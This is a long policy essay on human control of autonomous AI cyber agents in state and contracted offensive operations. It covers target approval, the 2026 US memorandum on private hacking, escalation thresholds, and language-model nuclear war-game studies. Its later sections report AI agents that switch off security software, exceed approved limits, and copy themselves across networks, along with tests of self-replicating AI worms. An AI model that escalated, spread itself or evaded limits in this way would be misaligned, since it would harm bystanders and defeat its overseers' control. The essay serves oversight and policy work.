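It is unclear how specific the instructions must be. The International Court of Justice has required instructions for each operation in which a violation occurs. The international lawyer James Crawford thought open-ended instructions could also make incidental acts attributable. The effective control test is stricter, since merely supplying a group with malware does not meet it. A state might therefore avoid attribution by giving a group a capable agent and letting the group choose the targets. That loophole seems more serious than an agent's disobedience, because a government can use it deliberately.

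Yang argues that current doctrine is hard to apply when an AI escalates an attack by itself, because it is unclear whether the escalation is a deliberate state act or a technical fault. Haataja's account largely resolves this problem for attribution, since a fault in a tool does not change who used it. Yang's distinction still matters for rules that require intent, including the ban on intervention and those defining most war crimes. Yang also warns that AI can forge the traces investigators use to identify attackers, so a victim may be unable to prove who is responsible even where the law on responsibility is clear.

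### A duty of human control, or only of lawful results?

Lawyers disagree on whether existing law implies a duty of human control. In 2019, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued that the purpose of the treaties on the laws of war is compliance with their principles, and that human control is "not, and should not be, an end in itself". Jensen, who quotes him in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, finds no legal basis for saying that autonomous systems can't comply. Ney's view still covers how people plan an attack as well as its outcome, because he includes the duty to take feasible precautions.

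The opposing argument is that the law gives these duties to people, so a commander who leaves an agent to verify the target and judge whether the harm is excessive has not fulfilled them. A more modest version is that the law requires human control whenever it is a feasible way to prevent unlawful harm. That would cover most attacks by today's agents, because their behavior is hard to predict and most networks serve civilians as well as armed forces.

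Ney's reading fits the treaties better because none of them requires a person to approve every attack. But he accepts that human control can be a useful way to comply. As long as agents sometimes make up findings, a commander who relies on an agent's unchecked report has hardly done everything feasible to verify the target. The choice between the readings would matter most for an agent reliable enough to make these judgments by itself. Under Ney's reading, a commander could rely on that agent, but the strict version of the opposing argument would still require a person.

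The case for an implied duty is much weaker in peacetime. The rules on sovereignty and intervention restrict what a state does to other states, but not how its officials reach their decisions. A government that wants a person to approve each new target of an espionage operation therefore has to write that rule itself.

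## Who should choose the targets, and how specific must the choice be?

A government writing its own rule on targets has to decide how precisely a person must name them. If an operation disrupts systems, a person should normally approve a list of the systems affected. If it only collects information, a narrow description of the systems can be enough. A goal that leaves the agent to choose the targets is too vague for either kind of operation.

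### A list, a class or a goal

An official who approves a list of targets names particular systems, such as individual servers. If she approves a class of targets, she gives a description and the agent applies it to the systems it finds. If she approves a goal, the agent works out which systems it needs to attack.

When a person names an organization as the target, how well they can predict which machines an agent will enter depends on the organization. A shipbuilder owns most of its network, so its name gives them a fair idea. They can learn almost nothing about a criminal group's servers from its name, because the group rents them under false names.

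In a hypothetical operation, a police unit wants an agent to disable the servers of a ransomware group, which encrypts companies' files and sells them the key. The group rents 40 servers from commercial hosting companies. It is the only customer on 34 of them, but the other 6 also host services for unrelated customers, including a bakery's website and a school's email. An official has to approve the operation.

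With a list, investigators find the servers first and bring the official 40 addresses, with the evidence for each and the names of any other users they have found. She can see that 6 are shared, so she might approve the other 34 and let the agent delete only the group's own files on the shared ones. The remaining errors are in the list. Investigators may have linked a server to the wrong people, overlooked a customer or checked so long ago that the server now has a new user. They may also have missed a 41st server that the group continues to use. But the agent has no permission to attack anything that isn't on the list, so the official can estimate the worst case before she signs.

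Suppose she instead approves a class, "every server that runs the group's control software". She knows the description, but not which machines match it or how many. All 40 servers match, and nothing draws her attention to the 6 with other customers. The description may also match a victim's computer that the group has taken over, or a decoy that researchers run to study the software. Even a low error rate matters when an agent examines many machines. If it checks 100,000 servers and wrongly matches one in 10,000, it adds 10 unrelated servers to the 40 real ones, and a fifth of its targets are mistakes.

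The official can narrow the class by excluding shared servers, but then the agent has to recognize them. If it recognizes only 4 of the 6, it still disables 2 that have other customers. She can also cap the number of machines. With a limit of 40, an agent that found 50 matches would have to come back and ask, and somebody would probably notice that the description was too broad.

If the official gives the agent a goal, such as "stop this group from attacking hospitals", she knows whom she wants to stop and why, but not whether the agent will touch the 40 servers. It might break into a hosting company's administration system and take thousands of customers offline along with the group, or attack the home computer of a member's relative. The agent can make all the errors it could make with a class, and it can also misjudge what the goal justifies. It would be hard to call any of this a breach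 afterwards, because she told the agent to stop the group and set no other limit.

### The US program for private companies

The most detailed public example of target approval is the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, which President Trump signed on August 12, 2026. It orders a program in which vetted US companies conduct espionage and effects operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control. The National Coordination Center, part of the Homeland Security Task Force, is to run the program.

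Two directors oversee the program, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They must review every "operations package" and approve it in writing before a company may act, and they may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force. One passage lets each director approve operations by their own department's personnel after "coordination" with the other, which is a weaker requirement than consent. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats written approval from both directors as necessary. It also notes that the reference to departmental personnel leaves open whether companies will carry out the operations or only prepare them for government staff.

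The memorandum doesn't define "package". *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) assumes it means a proposal with identified targets and procedures. Standard templates for identifying targets are supposed to settle what a package must contain. A template could require the addresses of all 40 servers and the names of their other users, or it could accept "infrastructure used by the group". The directors would sign in both cases, but they would learn about the bakery only if the template required the names of other users.

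Officials would also be choosing from targets that others propose. Companies may collect information about threats from business clients and public agencies, and use it to propose operations. WNYC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* describes the targets as "government-selected", but that is true only of the final decision. A company that hopes to be paid for operations has a reason to make its proposed targets look convincing.

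If a company discovers that it has exceeded the approved limits, it must stop, limit its use of data it shouldn't have collected, and immediately notify the center, which informs the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples of such errors all involve Americans or systems in the United States. They are only examples, but the published text contains no specific protection for a foreign bystander on a shared server. The duty to stop depends on how precise the approval was. Disabling a 35th server clearly exceeds a package that lists 34, but if the package covers "the group's infrastructure", the company can argue that the bakery's server was included. The Record reports that some security experts asked what the protocol would be if a company misidentified its target.

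### When nobody knows whether a group works for a state

The program may target only groups that are neither "an institutional part of a foreign government" nor "wholly operated" under a foreign government's direction. Officials must assume that a group meets this condition unless "clear intelligence" establishes that it doesn't.

CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes this as a ban on attacking state-associated groups, but the text is narrower. A gang that sometimes takes orders from an intelligence service and at other times robs companies isn't "wholly operated" by the state, so it would qualify as a target. Such gangs are common enough to matter. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* that the line between criminal hackers and the government is hard to draw in Russia. CSIS adds that North Korean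 state hackers commit cybercrime to evade sanctions and that some Chinese hackers do it on the side for money.

There is a reasonable case for the presumption. Governments use criminal groups as proxies partly because the link is difficult to prove, and without the presumption a government could shield its proxies by hiding that link. But an agent that has to judge whether a newly discovered group qualifies as a target would treat missing information as permission. The worse it searches for state connections, the fewer it finds and the more groups it may attack. If it misses a real connection, a foreign government may believe that the United States deliberately attacked one of that government's units. A person with access to classified intelligence should therefore decide on a group's status before any agent starts work.

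### What the memorandum leaves open about AI

The White House memorandum has no separate rule for AI agents. It directs the center to use automation "to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", which could mean little more than faster paperwork. Just Security notes that nothing in the memorandum prohibits the use of agents.

Faster paperwork could still change who chooses the targets. If an AI fills in the target templates and a director signs dozens of them a day, the AI could do much of the choosing, as in the Mexican intrusions.

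Companies have their own reasons to be careful. Crowell's legal analysis *License to Hack* warns that agents make it more likely that an operation will exceed its approved limits, which could cost a company its bond (at least $1 million, if the contract requires one) or lead to lawsuits. Cooper and Chertoff explain that under a recent Supreme Court decision, contractors can't claim the government's immunity for conduct that it didn't specifically order or authorize. A company whose agent bypassed its limits would lack that immunity. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, similarly said in a panel discussion that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions with no discretion, according to IST's summary in *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). A well-advised company might therefore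 insist on a named list of targets, because under a vague order it would have to prove afterwards what the order covered.

The operating procedures, which could answer many of these questions, were due by October 11. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on October 15 the government was still working to staff the program's leadership, and that payment and legal protection for companies were unresolved. A week later, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) still described the program as one the center had been directed to build. The procedures do not appear to have been made public by early December. The agencies may have finished them privately, since parts have to follow a classified annex.

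### Eight proposed safeguards

Just Security proposed eight conditions in August for any use of AI in the program:

1. The government tests each AI system beforehand on realistic, secure cyber ranges.
2. Senior officials certify that the system is fit for use and political leaders certify that using it is appropriate. Congressional committees learn of each decision and the reasons for it, including refusals.
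3. Operators monitor the system in real time, during testing as well as operations.
4. The system has built-in means for trained operators to intervene, restrict it or shut it down.
5. Detailed logs that nobody can alter record what it does.
6. AI operations target only entities where the benefit clearly outweighs the risks, including the risk of losing control of the agent.
7. Companies face stronger penalties for breach of contract, negligence or recklessness when they use AI.
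8. Companies report more strictly when an AI operation exceeds its limits, and the center passes this on to Congress, with as much public disclosure as possible.

These conditions would considerably improve the published text, especially the logs, which could record servers that an agent touched but left out of its own report. But only the sixth condition concerns the choice of targets, and it applies to entities rather than to individual machines. The ransomware group could easily meet that condition, and an agent with a loosely worded order could then disable all 40 servers, including the 6 shared ones. There also needs to be a rule on how precisely a package must identify machines.

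CSIS's main recommendation has the same limitation, because it also identifies targets by group. Under it, the government would give companies a "whitelist" of potential targets, together with the intelligence behind it, to remove doubt about which groups are in and out of bounds. Companies would then not have to guess whether a group has links to a state, because that would be settled in advance.

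Other critics think the program is badly designed whatever tools it uses. Jason Kikta, of the software company Automox, told the IST panel that it was "farcical" to suppose companies could identify attackers better than the National Security Agency (NSA). Nick Leiserson of IST was more concerned about "deconfliction", the check that one agency's operation won't disrupt another's. A company that skipped this check might disable a server that prosecutors are secretly monitoring before an indictment, but requiring it would remove much of the speed that private companies were supposed to provide.

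Deconfliction is also a strong practical reason to list targets by name. The prosecutors can object only if they know which server the company intends to disable. An order to "stop the group" doesn't identify a server they could check against their own cases.

### What Britain and the US military disclose

The UK's National Cyber Force, a joint unit of the armed forces and the intelligence services, published principles in 2023 under which its operations are meant to be accountable, precise and calibrated. Roughly, this means that they are lawful and subject to oversight, that they are carefully aimed, and that someone has assessed their impact. The precision principle would count against disabling the bakery's website, but it doesn't specify whether a minister or commander must see a list of servers.

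British law allows much broader approvals. Under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can authorize a particular act abroad, acts of a specified description, or acts in the course of a specified operation. These options roughly correspond to approving a list of targets, a class of targets, or something close to a goal. Ministers can attach conditions, so they could require a list for disruptive operations by agents without a new law, but outsiders would not normally learn whether such a rule existed.

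The US military discloses even less about how it approves targets. Presidential Policy Directive 20, an Obama-era policy that leaked in 2013, required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. According to Cooper and Chertoff, the first Trump administration replaced it in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, saying it wanted to let commanders act more freely. The government has not published the memorandum's full text. Congress gets some insight after the fact, because the Pentagon must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation.

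The FBI is slightly more open. According to Mondaq's *Declassified*, its September 2026 strategy includes a program of court-authorized network operations and the use of agentic AI subject to human review and legal controls. It is unclear what a person would review. The program for private companies has the most explicit public rule of these, since it requires written approval of every operation.

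### Does a useful agent have to find its own targets?

An agent that may attack only listed targets can seem hardly worth having, because investigators rarely know a group's whole network in advance and agents are good at finding the rest. Suppose the agent enters one of the 40 listed servers and discovers 12 more, including the group's backup. If it disables the 40 and then waits for permission to attack the others, it will have warned the group, which may be running again from the backup by evening.

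This is a good objection to a list that nobody can extend, but an agent can find a server without attacking it immediately. It can queue each new system, with its evidence, for an official to decide on. In this case, it would also wait to disable any servers until it had finished mapping the network. The official would then decide on all 52 servers together, and the agent would disable the approved ones simultaneously, before the group could react. The US program could already work like this, because its espionage operations may collect information for later effects operations. One package could cover finding the servers and another disabling them.

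The agent still needs some freedom during the mapping stage, since it often can't tell whose server it has found without entering it. Approving a class of servers instead of each one is therefore easier to defend at this stage. The official might let the agent enter up to 20 servers that exchange control traffic with the known 40, for ten days and without changing anything beyond what entry requires. A mistake would invade an unrelated customer's privacy, which is a real harm, but it would not cut off the school's email.

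Delay is a more serious problem for the queue. GTG-1002's operators needed only minutes to approve a step, but they didn't have to consult half a dozen government departments. CSIS warns that working out a group's ties to a state could take months, and the chance to act may have passed by then. That question concerns the group as a whole, so officials can answer it once, before the operation, and revisit it only if new evidence appears. For each new server, they need to know who else uses it and whether another agency has an interest in it. A duty officer with the right contacts might find that out in hours.

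Some operations can't wait hours, and some have too many targets for anyone to review. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, may include 50,000 machines whose owners don't know they are part of it. An official would learn little from a list that long, so she would have to approve a class of machines defined by a description, and the action should be correspondingly mild, such as a command that makes the malicious software delete itself. Cooper and Chertoff note that US law enforcement has usually carried out such takedowns with a court's authorization, in coordination with foreign partners, or both, so somebody outside the team that wrote the description sees it. The official can also ask for a test. If analysts check a random 500 of the matching machines by hand and find 5 that aren't infected, she should expect about 500 mistakes among the 50,000, and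 can decide whether the command is harmless enough to accept them.

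## Which actions should need a new human decision?

An agent should wait for a new human decision before it disrupts a system or enters equipment that controls machinery, and whenever it finds that an approved action could harm people nobody had considered. A duty officer can make most of these decisions. If ministers had to make them all, officials would probably start asking for broader permissions, and each approval would restrict the agent less.

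### How an operation becomes graver without a new order

In the shipbuilder example, the officer orders the agent to copy the design files for one engine. To do that, the agent gets administrator rights on a file server. The same rights let it read the company's medical and payroll records, and it copies some of these too because they mention the engineers. When security software flags the copying, the agent switches the software off. The extra load slows the server so much that the designers can't work for an afternoon. The operation has moved from access to collection to disruption, and every step followed from the original order.

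The step from an office network to machinery can be just as gradual. Companies often link the two so that managers can follow production. An agent looking for engine test results might follow such a link and end up on the computer that runs the pumps in the shipbuilder's dry dock. Even scanning the network there is risky, because some older industrial controllers crash when scanned. In 2015, intruders made the same move deliberately. They had entered the office networks of Ukrainian power companies months earlier, and they used stolen passwords to reach the control systems and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers.

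The White House memorandum on private companies counts an operation as surveillance even if it involves "manipulation or temporary disruption", as long as the surveillance needs it and nobody intends it to cause physical effects or make infrastructure less usable. Switching off the security software would probably meet this test. Slowing the server might too, since nobody meant to do it. Intent is a reasonable test for people because they can explain what they were trying to do, but a better test for an agent is something that shows up in a log, such as whether a service stopped or a setting changed.

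### What the victim can tell

Suppose the shipbuilder's security staff find the agent on the pump computer. They see a stolen password, a hidden account and copied wiring diagrams. A spy who wants to know how many ships the yard can repair would leave these traces. So would a saboteur who plans to flood the dock, because he first has to learn how the pumps work. The agent's instructions might show whether it was sent to spy or to sabotage, but they are probably on a server in another country.

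Victims therefore have to infer the purpose partly from the choice of target. In 2024, US agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group inside American energy, water and transport networks, was preparing for sabotage in a crisis, partly because its targets made little sense for ordinary espionage. China denied involvement. This inference works only if somebody chose the targets for a purpose. If an agent reached the pumps only because it followed a link, the shipbuilder's government would, by the same reasoning, suspect a plan that doesn't exist.

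Any hidden access to machinery should therefore need an officer's approval, even if the agent changes nothing there. Requiring approval only when the agent is about to stop a pump would be too late if the other government already regards the access as a threat.

### Approval by a president or minister

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report in 2026 on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. These would be able to run a whole campaign of a kind that now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on the report. The institute proposes several safeguards for governments that use such agents:

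- **Senior approval.** A president, minister or similarly senior official would authorize high-risk offensive operations, much as presidents already authorize covert action in the United States.
- **A documented risk assessment.** Before approval, the agency would have to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of losing control and that the operation is lawful.
- **Legislative oversight.** Selected committees would receive classified briefings and annual reports, and could use their control over funding.
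- **Constant supervision.** Where an agent is meant to destroy physical systems, a person would stay on the loop at all times and be able to override it immediately. The institute offers this as an example of a rule that agencies might adopt.
- **Prohibited targets.** States would promise not to use these agents against nuclear command, control and communications systems, or against critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids.

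The recommendation does not define "high-risk", so each government would have to decide which operations reach the minister. It also focuses on very capable agents, even though a much weaker one could shut down a small hospital.

Supervision seems too weak a safeguard against physical destruction, because the damage may be impossible to undo if the supervisor reacts too late. These operations take a long time to prepare, so making the agent wait for the supervisor's approval before the destructive command would usually add little delay.

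The institute words the promise on infrastructure in two ways. In the stronger version, states would not use agents against critical infrastructure at all, which would seem to rule out spying on a power company. In the version that Just Security published, states would affirm that existing norms against attacking infrastructure also apply to agents, so spying would remain possible.

The institute does not propose a general ban because it expects one to fail. Governments have strong incentives to build these agents, earlier attempts at "cyber arms control" achieved little, and states have not agreed on a binding treaty even for lethal autonomous weapons. None of this settles whether a ban would be desirable. The same obstacles apply to some extent to the narrower promises, since no government can easily check whether another keeps them. The promise on nuclear systems has the best chance, because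 a state that breaks it risks a nuclear attack on itself.

### Action, target or consequence

A government can define "high-risk" by what the agent does, which system it affects, or what is likely to happen as a result.

A threshold based on the action is the easiest to enforce. Software can hold back any command that deletes files, stops a service or changes a controller's settings until a person approves it. But the same kind of command can do very little harm or a great deal. Deleting a criminal's temporary files would need approval, while copying a list of a government's informants would not, even though it could lead to deaths. A rule that covered only commands to machinery would also miss attacks like the one on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, when criminals encrypted some of the company's business computers and the company shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution.

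If the threshold depends on the target, the officer can often apply it before the operation by finding out who owns the network. The institute's list of prohibited targets works this way. But such a list treats a harmless change to a power company's recruitment page the same as an attack on the power supply. It can also miss dangerous targets that look ordinary. Before NotPetya, hardly anyone would have put a maker of accounting software on a list of critical infrastructure.

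The White House memorandum bans "Critical Outcomes", its term for likely deaths, serious injuries or uses of force. This threshold is based on the expected consequence, which comes closest to what people care about, but somebody has to predict that consequence. The word "likely" also allows many small risks. If each of 100 operations has an independent 2 percent chance of killing someone, no single operation is likely to kill, but there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. An operation that deletes the payroll records of 200,000 people might also be allowed, because it probably wouldn't injure anyone or count as force.

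A lower bar applies once an operation is approved. If a company comes to reasonably believe that the operation "may" have a Critical Outcome, it must notify the National Coordination Center immediately. The memorandum explicitly requires the company to stop when an operation exceeds its approved limits, but not in this case, although the operating procedures may add that requirement. "May" would be too low a bar for deciding who must approve an operation, because a cautious analyst can imagine a death from almost any disruption, so nearly every operation would go to the most senior official.

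The thresholds work better together. The action can determine when the agent stops, because software can detect a command to delete files without assessing its importance. A person then considers the target and the likely consequences to decide who should approve the action. If the agent wants to delete the ransomware group's files from a server that only the group uses, the duty officer can decide. If a clinic uses the same server, the request goes to someone more senior, with evidence about what the clinic would lose.

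### Have cyber operations led to war?

Decades of offensive cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation. NotPetya caused billions of dollars in losses worldwide, and no government treated it as a reason for war. This is good evidence that not every unapproved disruption will start a conflict.

Just Security attributes the restraint in past cyber operations partly to the human operators, who calibrated their operations carefully and could pause, redirect or abort them. If that is right, the record is less reassuring about agents, because it comes from operations in which people made the decisions that governments may now hand over. Other causes of restraint don't depend on who runs the operation. War remains extremely costly, and governments can usually contact each other before a cyber incident gets out of hand.

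The institute worries most about cases that leave no time for that contact. Armed forces increasingly run conventional and nuclear operations over the same satellites and networks, so an agent sent to disable ordinary military communications could interrupt a nuclear warning system. The other side might take this for the start of a first strike. A Russian land-based missile would take only about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so leaders might have to respond before anyone could explain the mistake.

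A promise to avoid nuclear systems would not fully prevent this, because governments have good reasons to keep secret which networks have a nuclear role, so the attacker may not know. An agent should therefore treat any military communications system as forbidden unless a person with access to intelligence has cleared it beforehand.

### Crises played by language models

Researchers have also had language models play state leaders in a crisis. These studies tested what models recommend or choose as strategists, and none tested an agent inside a network, so they are most relevant to officials who ask a model whether to escalate.

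In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

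GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It played few games of either kind, apparently six and eight, and Payne notes that the deadline games also used different scenarios. The result still matters for cyber operations because an order with an expiry date gives the agent a deadline. Expiry dates remain a sensible limit, but testers should check how an agent behaves as one approaches.

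The simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player. The opponent saw the action and had to guess the intention behind it, as a government would if an agent exceeded its orders. Some models then tried to benefit from their accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them more willing to take risks.

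A much larger test found far less use of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers. Threats to use them were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

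GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models don't fully explain the gap. Part of it comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in a little over a quarter of such games, still well below 64 percent. The rest is probably because the models faced an opponent who also escalated and each game ended with a winner.

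For an official seeking advice, how much the answers vary may matter more than their averages. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asks only once wouldn't see this variation. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

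This study is also limited because the models answered one multiple-choice question at a time and the researchers had no human answers for comparison. Both studies were in English, a limitation that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out in Payne's games. In that paper's tests, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese, according to Jensen and colleagues.

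Better instructions can reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day war game in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. When they told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its escalation score, averaged over ten runs, fell by 57 percent. Making its output less random reduced the score by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

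That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment used a single model that was already weak in 2025, and it did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals. The original war game, by Rivera and colleagues, included a scenario that began with a cyberattack, but Elbaum and Panter tested only the neutral one. A lower average is also not enough if one bad decision can cause a crisis. Agencies should use such instructions because they take almost no effort to add, but a person should still approve any escalation.

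### Delay and broad permissions

The main practical objection to senior approval is that ministers have little time. A minister who spends 20 minutes on each request would need 100 hours a year for 300 requests, and agents could easily produce more than that. While a request waits, the target may fix the weakness that let the agent in. Officials who have lost a few operations this way will be tempted to ask once for permission to "disrupt the shipbuilder's work as necessary until December". Even with a minister's signature, that order gives humans much less control than a duty officer's permission to stop two named servers on Tuesday night.

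The first Trump administration replaced the Obama-era approval policy so that commanders could act more freely, which gives the objection some support. But governments publish almost nothing about how long such approvals take, so outsiders can't tell how many operations the old policy delayed or whether the delays did harm.

The objection is a strong one to sending every escalation to a minister, but much weaker if each one only needs a human decision. An attacker usually chooses when to disrupt a system, so waiting a few hours rarely matters. A duty officer who is always available can decide routine cases, leaving the minister the few that could kill people, damage essential services or provoke another state.

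Some cases are urgent, and for these an official can give permission in advance without making it broad. Suppose investigators expect the ransomware group to attack a hospital. The official could approve disabling the 34 servers that only the group uses, for the next two weeks, if a person confirms that the group has begun encrypting the hospital's files. She has seen the list of servers and knows who would lose service, and only the timing remains open. The confirmation should come from the hospital or an analyst, because an agent that wrongly reported an attack would otherwise be authorizing itself. (Automated defenses that strike back have even less time for such a check.)

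Advance permissions can still pile up until they cover almost everything an agency does. A minister can prevent this by limiting how many are in force at once and letting each one expire unless someone checks the servers again.

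## Should an agent ever be allowed to spread by itself?

An agent should be allowed to spread by itself only within a network that a person has approved, and only if something the agent can't change limits how many copies it makes and how long they run. A person should decide whether it can spread to another organization. A complete ban would be simpler, but it would stop an agent from moving between two computers in the same office, which most intrusions require.

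### One decision, many entries

When an officer leaves choices to an agent, most of its mistakes happen one at a time. If it tries a bad password on the shipbuilder's file server, the login fails and she can change its instructions. But if the agent copies itself by mistake, each copy can make the same mistake and create more copies.

Suppose she approves a single copy, and each copy makes three more before it stops. After five rounds there are 363 more copies, and she has not reviewed the entry of any of them. If one of the first three landed in the maintenance contractor's network because the agent mistook it for the shipbuilder's, that copy and its descendants make up 121 of the 363.

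### How much can happen in a minute

In January 2003, the Slammer worm attacked computers running Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

If the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds, it doubles about 7.1 times in a minute, so one infected machine becomes about 133. If someone noticed the worm when it had reached 100 machines and took a minute to respond, it would by then be on about 13,000.

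Ten minutes of doubling at that rate would give more than 10²¹ machines, so growth has to slow. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, explains why. Slammer chose addresses at random, and as it spread, more of its attempts hit machines it had already infected. In the standard model, new infections per second are proportional to I × (1 − I/N), where I is the number of infected machines and N the number of vulnerable ones. At first the part in brackets is close to 1 and the worm keeps doubling. Once it has infected half the vulnerable machines, each copy finds new victims at half the original rate. Slammer also slowed itself by filling the network connections its copies shared. It reached its full scanning rate after about three minutes.

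The Slammer worm's traffic was so distinctive that many sites easily blocked it within an hour, but by then the worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine, at least 75,000 in all. It contained no code meant to do damage, yet the traffic alone led to canceled flights and broken cash machines. An officer who approves a self-spreading tool only for espionage could cause similar disruption.

Other worms leave more time. Code Red, in 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so a one-minute delay would have let it grow by about 2 percent. It spread more slowly than Slammer because it had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, while Slammer fitted into a single packet and needed no reply.

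### Which limits worked in earlier worms

| Worm | Intended targets | Built-in limits | Actual spread | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | Internet computers in general, apparently as an experiment | A check for existing copies, which it sometimes ignored | Thousands of machines, about a tenth of the internet, within a day | Machines slowed down or stopped working |
| Stuxnet (discovered 2010) | An industrial control system in Iran | Sabotage only of matching equipment; three infections per USB stick; a stop date | About 100,000 machines, in more than 155 countries | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges |
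| WannaCry (2017) | Any vulnerable Windows computer | It stopped if a certain web address answered | Hundreds of thousands of machines within days | Encrypted files; disruption of Britain's National Health Service |
| NotPetya (2017) | Mainly organizations in Ukraine | It spread mostly inside networks it had entered and skipped machines with a certain file | Companies around the world | More than $10 billion |

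The Morris worm's limit on duplicate copies failed because its author, the graduate student Robert Morris, deliberately weakened it. The worm checked whether each machine already had a copy. Morris feared that administrators would fake a positive result, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. Copies piled up until machines could do little besides run them.

Stuxnet had the most careful limits of the four, with mixed results. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) traced 12,000 infections back to five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. The worm spread only through local networks and USB sticks, but it still reached computers in 1,800 network domains. Symantec attributes this to the original victims' collaboration with partner organizations, the same kind of connection as the shipbuilder's link to its contractor. The limit of three infections per USB stick slowed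 the worm but couldn't cap the total, because each infected computer could infect more sticks.

The stop date in June 2012 came two years after the worm's discovery, much too late to prevent most of this. An earlier version was due to stop on July 4, 2009, and the attackers built its replacement 12 days before then. The earlier stop date therefore forced somebody to decide whether to continue, but the replacement could run for three years.

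Stuxnet's condition for doing damage worked much better, because it limited the sabotage to equipment that matched its target. According to Iran Times, international inspectors found in late 2009 that Iran's Natanz plant had stopped using 1,000 centrifuges, so Stuxnet had probably disabled many of them.

A security researcher halted most of WannaCry's spread by registering the web address it checked, without knowing that this would stop it. The check may not have been meant as a limit, and it didn't stop the worm on infected machines that couldn't reach the address. NotPetya mostly spread within the networks it entered, but it still reached other countries because multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere.

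These cases suggest that a limit on damage works well if the program checks it on each machine before acting. Limits on spread failed when they relied on network connections to define the target, because those connections extend beyond the target organization.

### What AI models have done in tests

Defenders can stop a traditional worm by fixing the weaknesses it exploits, but an AI agent can look for another way in. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a preprint still under peer review, describes a test of such a worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm used an unmodified, publicly available model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor.

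In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took full control of about 23 machines on average and installed working copies of itself on about 20, or 62 percent of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. Only 44 percent of break-in attempts succeeded, but other copies could retry where one had failed. The worm also used public advisories to break into three machines with weaknesses that became public after its model's training had ended.

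The conditions favored the attacker. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach all the others, and the network had no antivirus software or active defense. In the main runs, the worm also used a shared pool of processors that the researchers supplied. In a separate test with real processors attached, it set up a new copy of both the model and the agent in 69 percent of 32 attempts. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because it had to reason at length about each machine. A supervisor would have had time to intervene, though Guan and colleagues expect faster models and hardware to shorten that time.

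*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) tested whether a model could break into a server and set up a working copy there. Of the models that copied themselves, Qwen3.6-27B did best, succeeding in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. In one demonstration, after a single instruction, it copied itself across a chain of three further machines on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The Claude models had no access to their own files, so they copied a Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with 6 percent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

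These targets were easy too. Each had one simple weakness, no defenses, a suitable graphics processor and login details stored where an intruder could find them. Air and colleagues also told the agent which server to attack, and they think finding such servers on the real internet is probably the main obstacle. Copies may also do worse than the original. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent of first attempts, but its copies managed 9 percent in the second round and 6 percent in the third, though against different targets.

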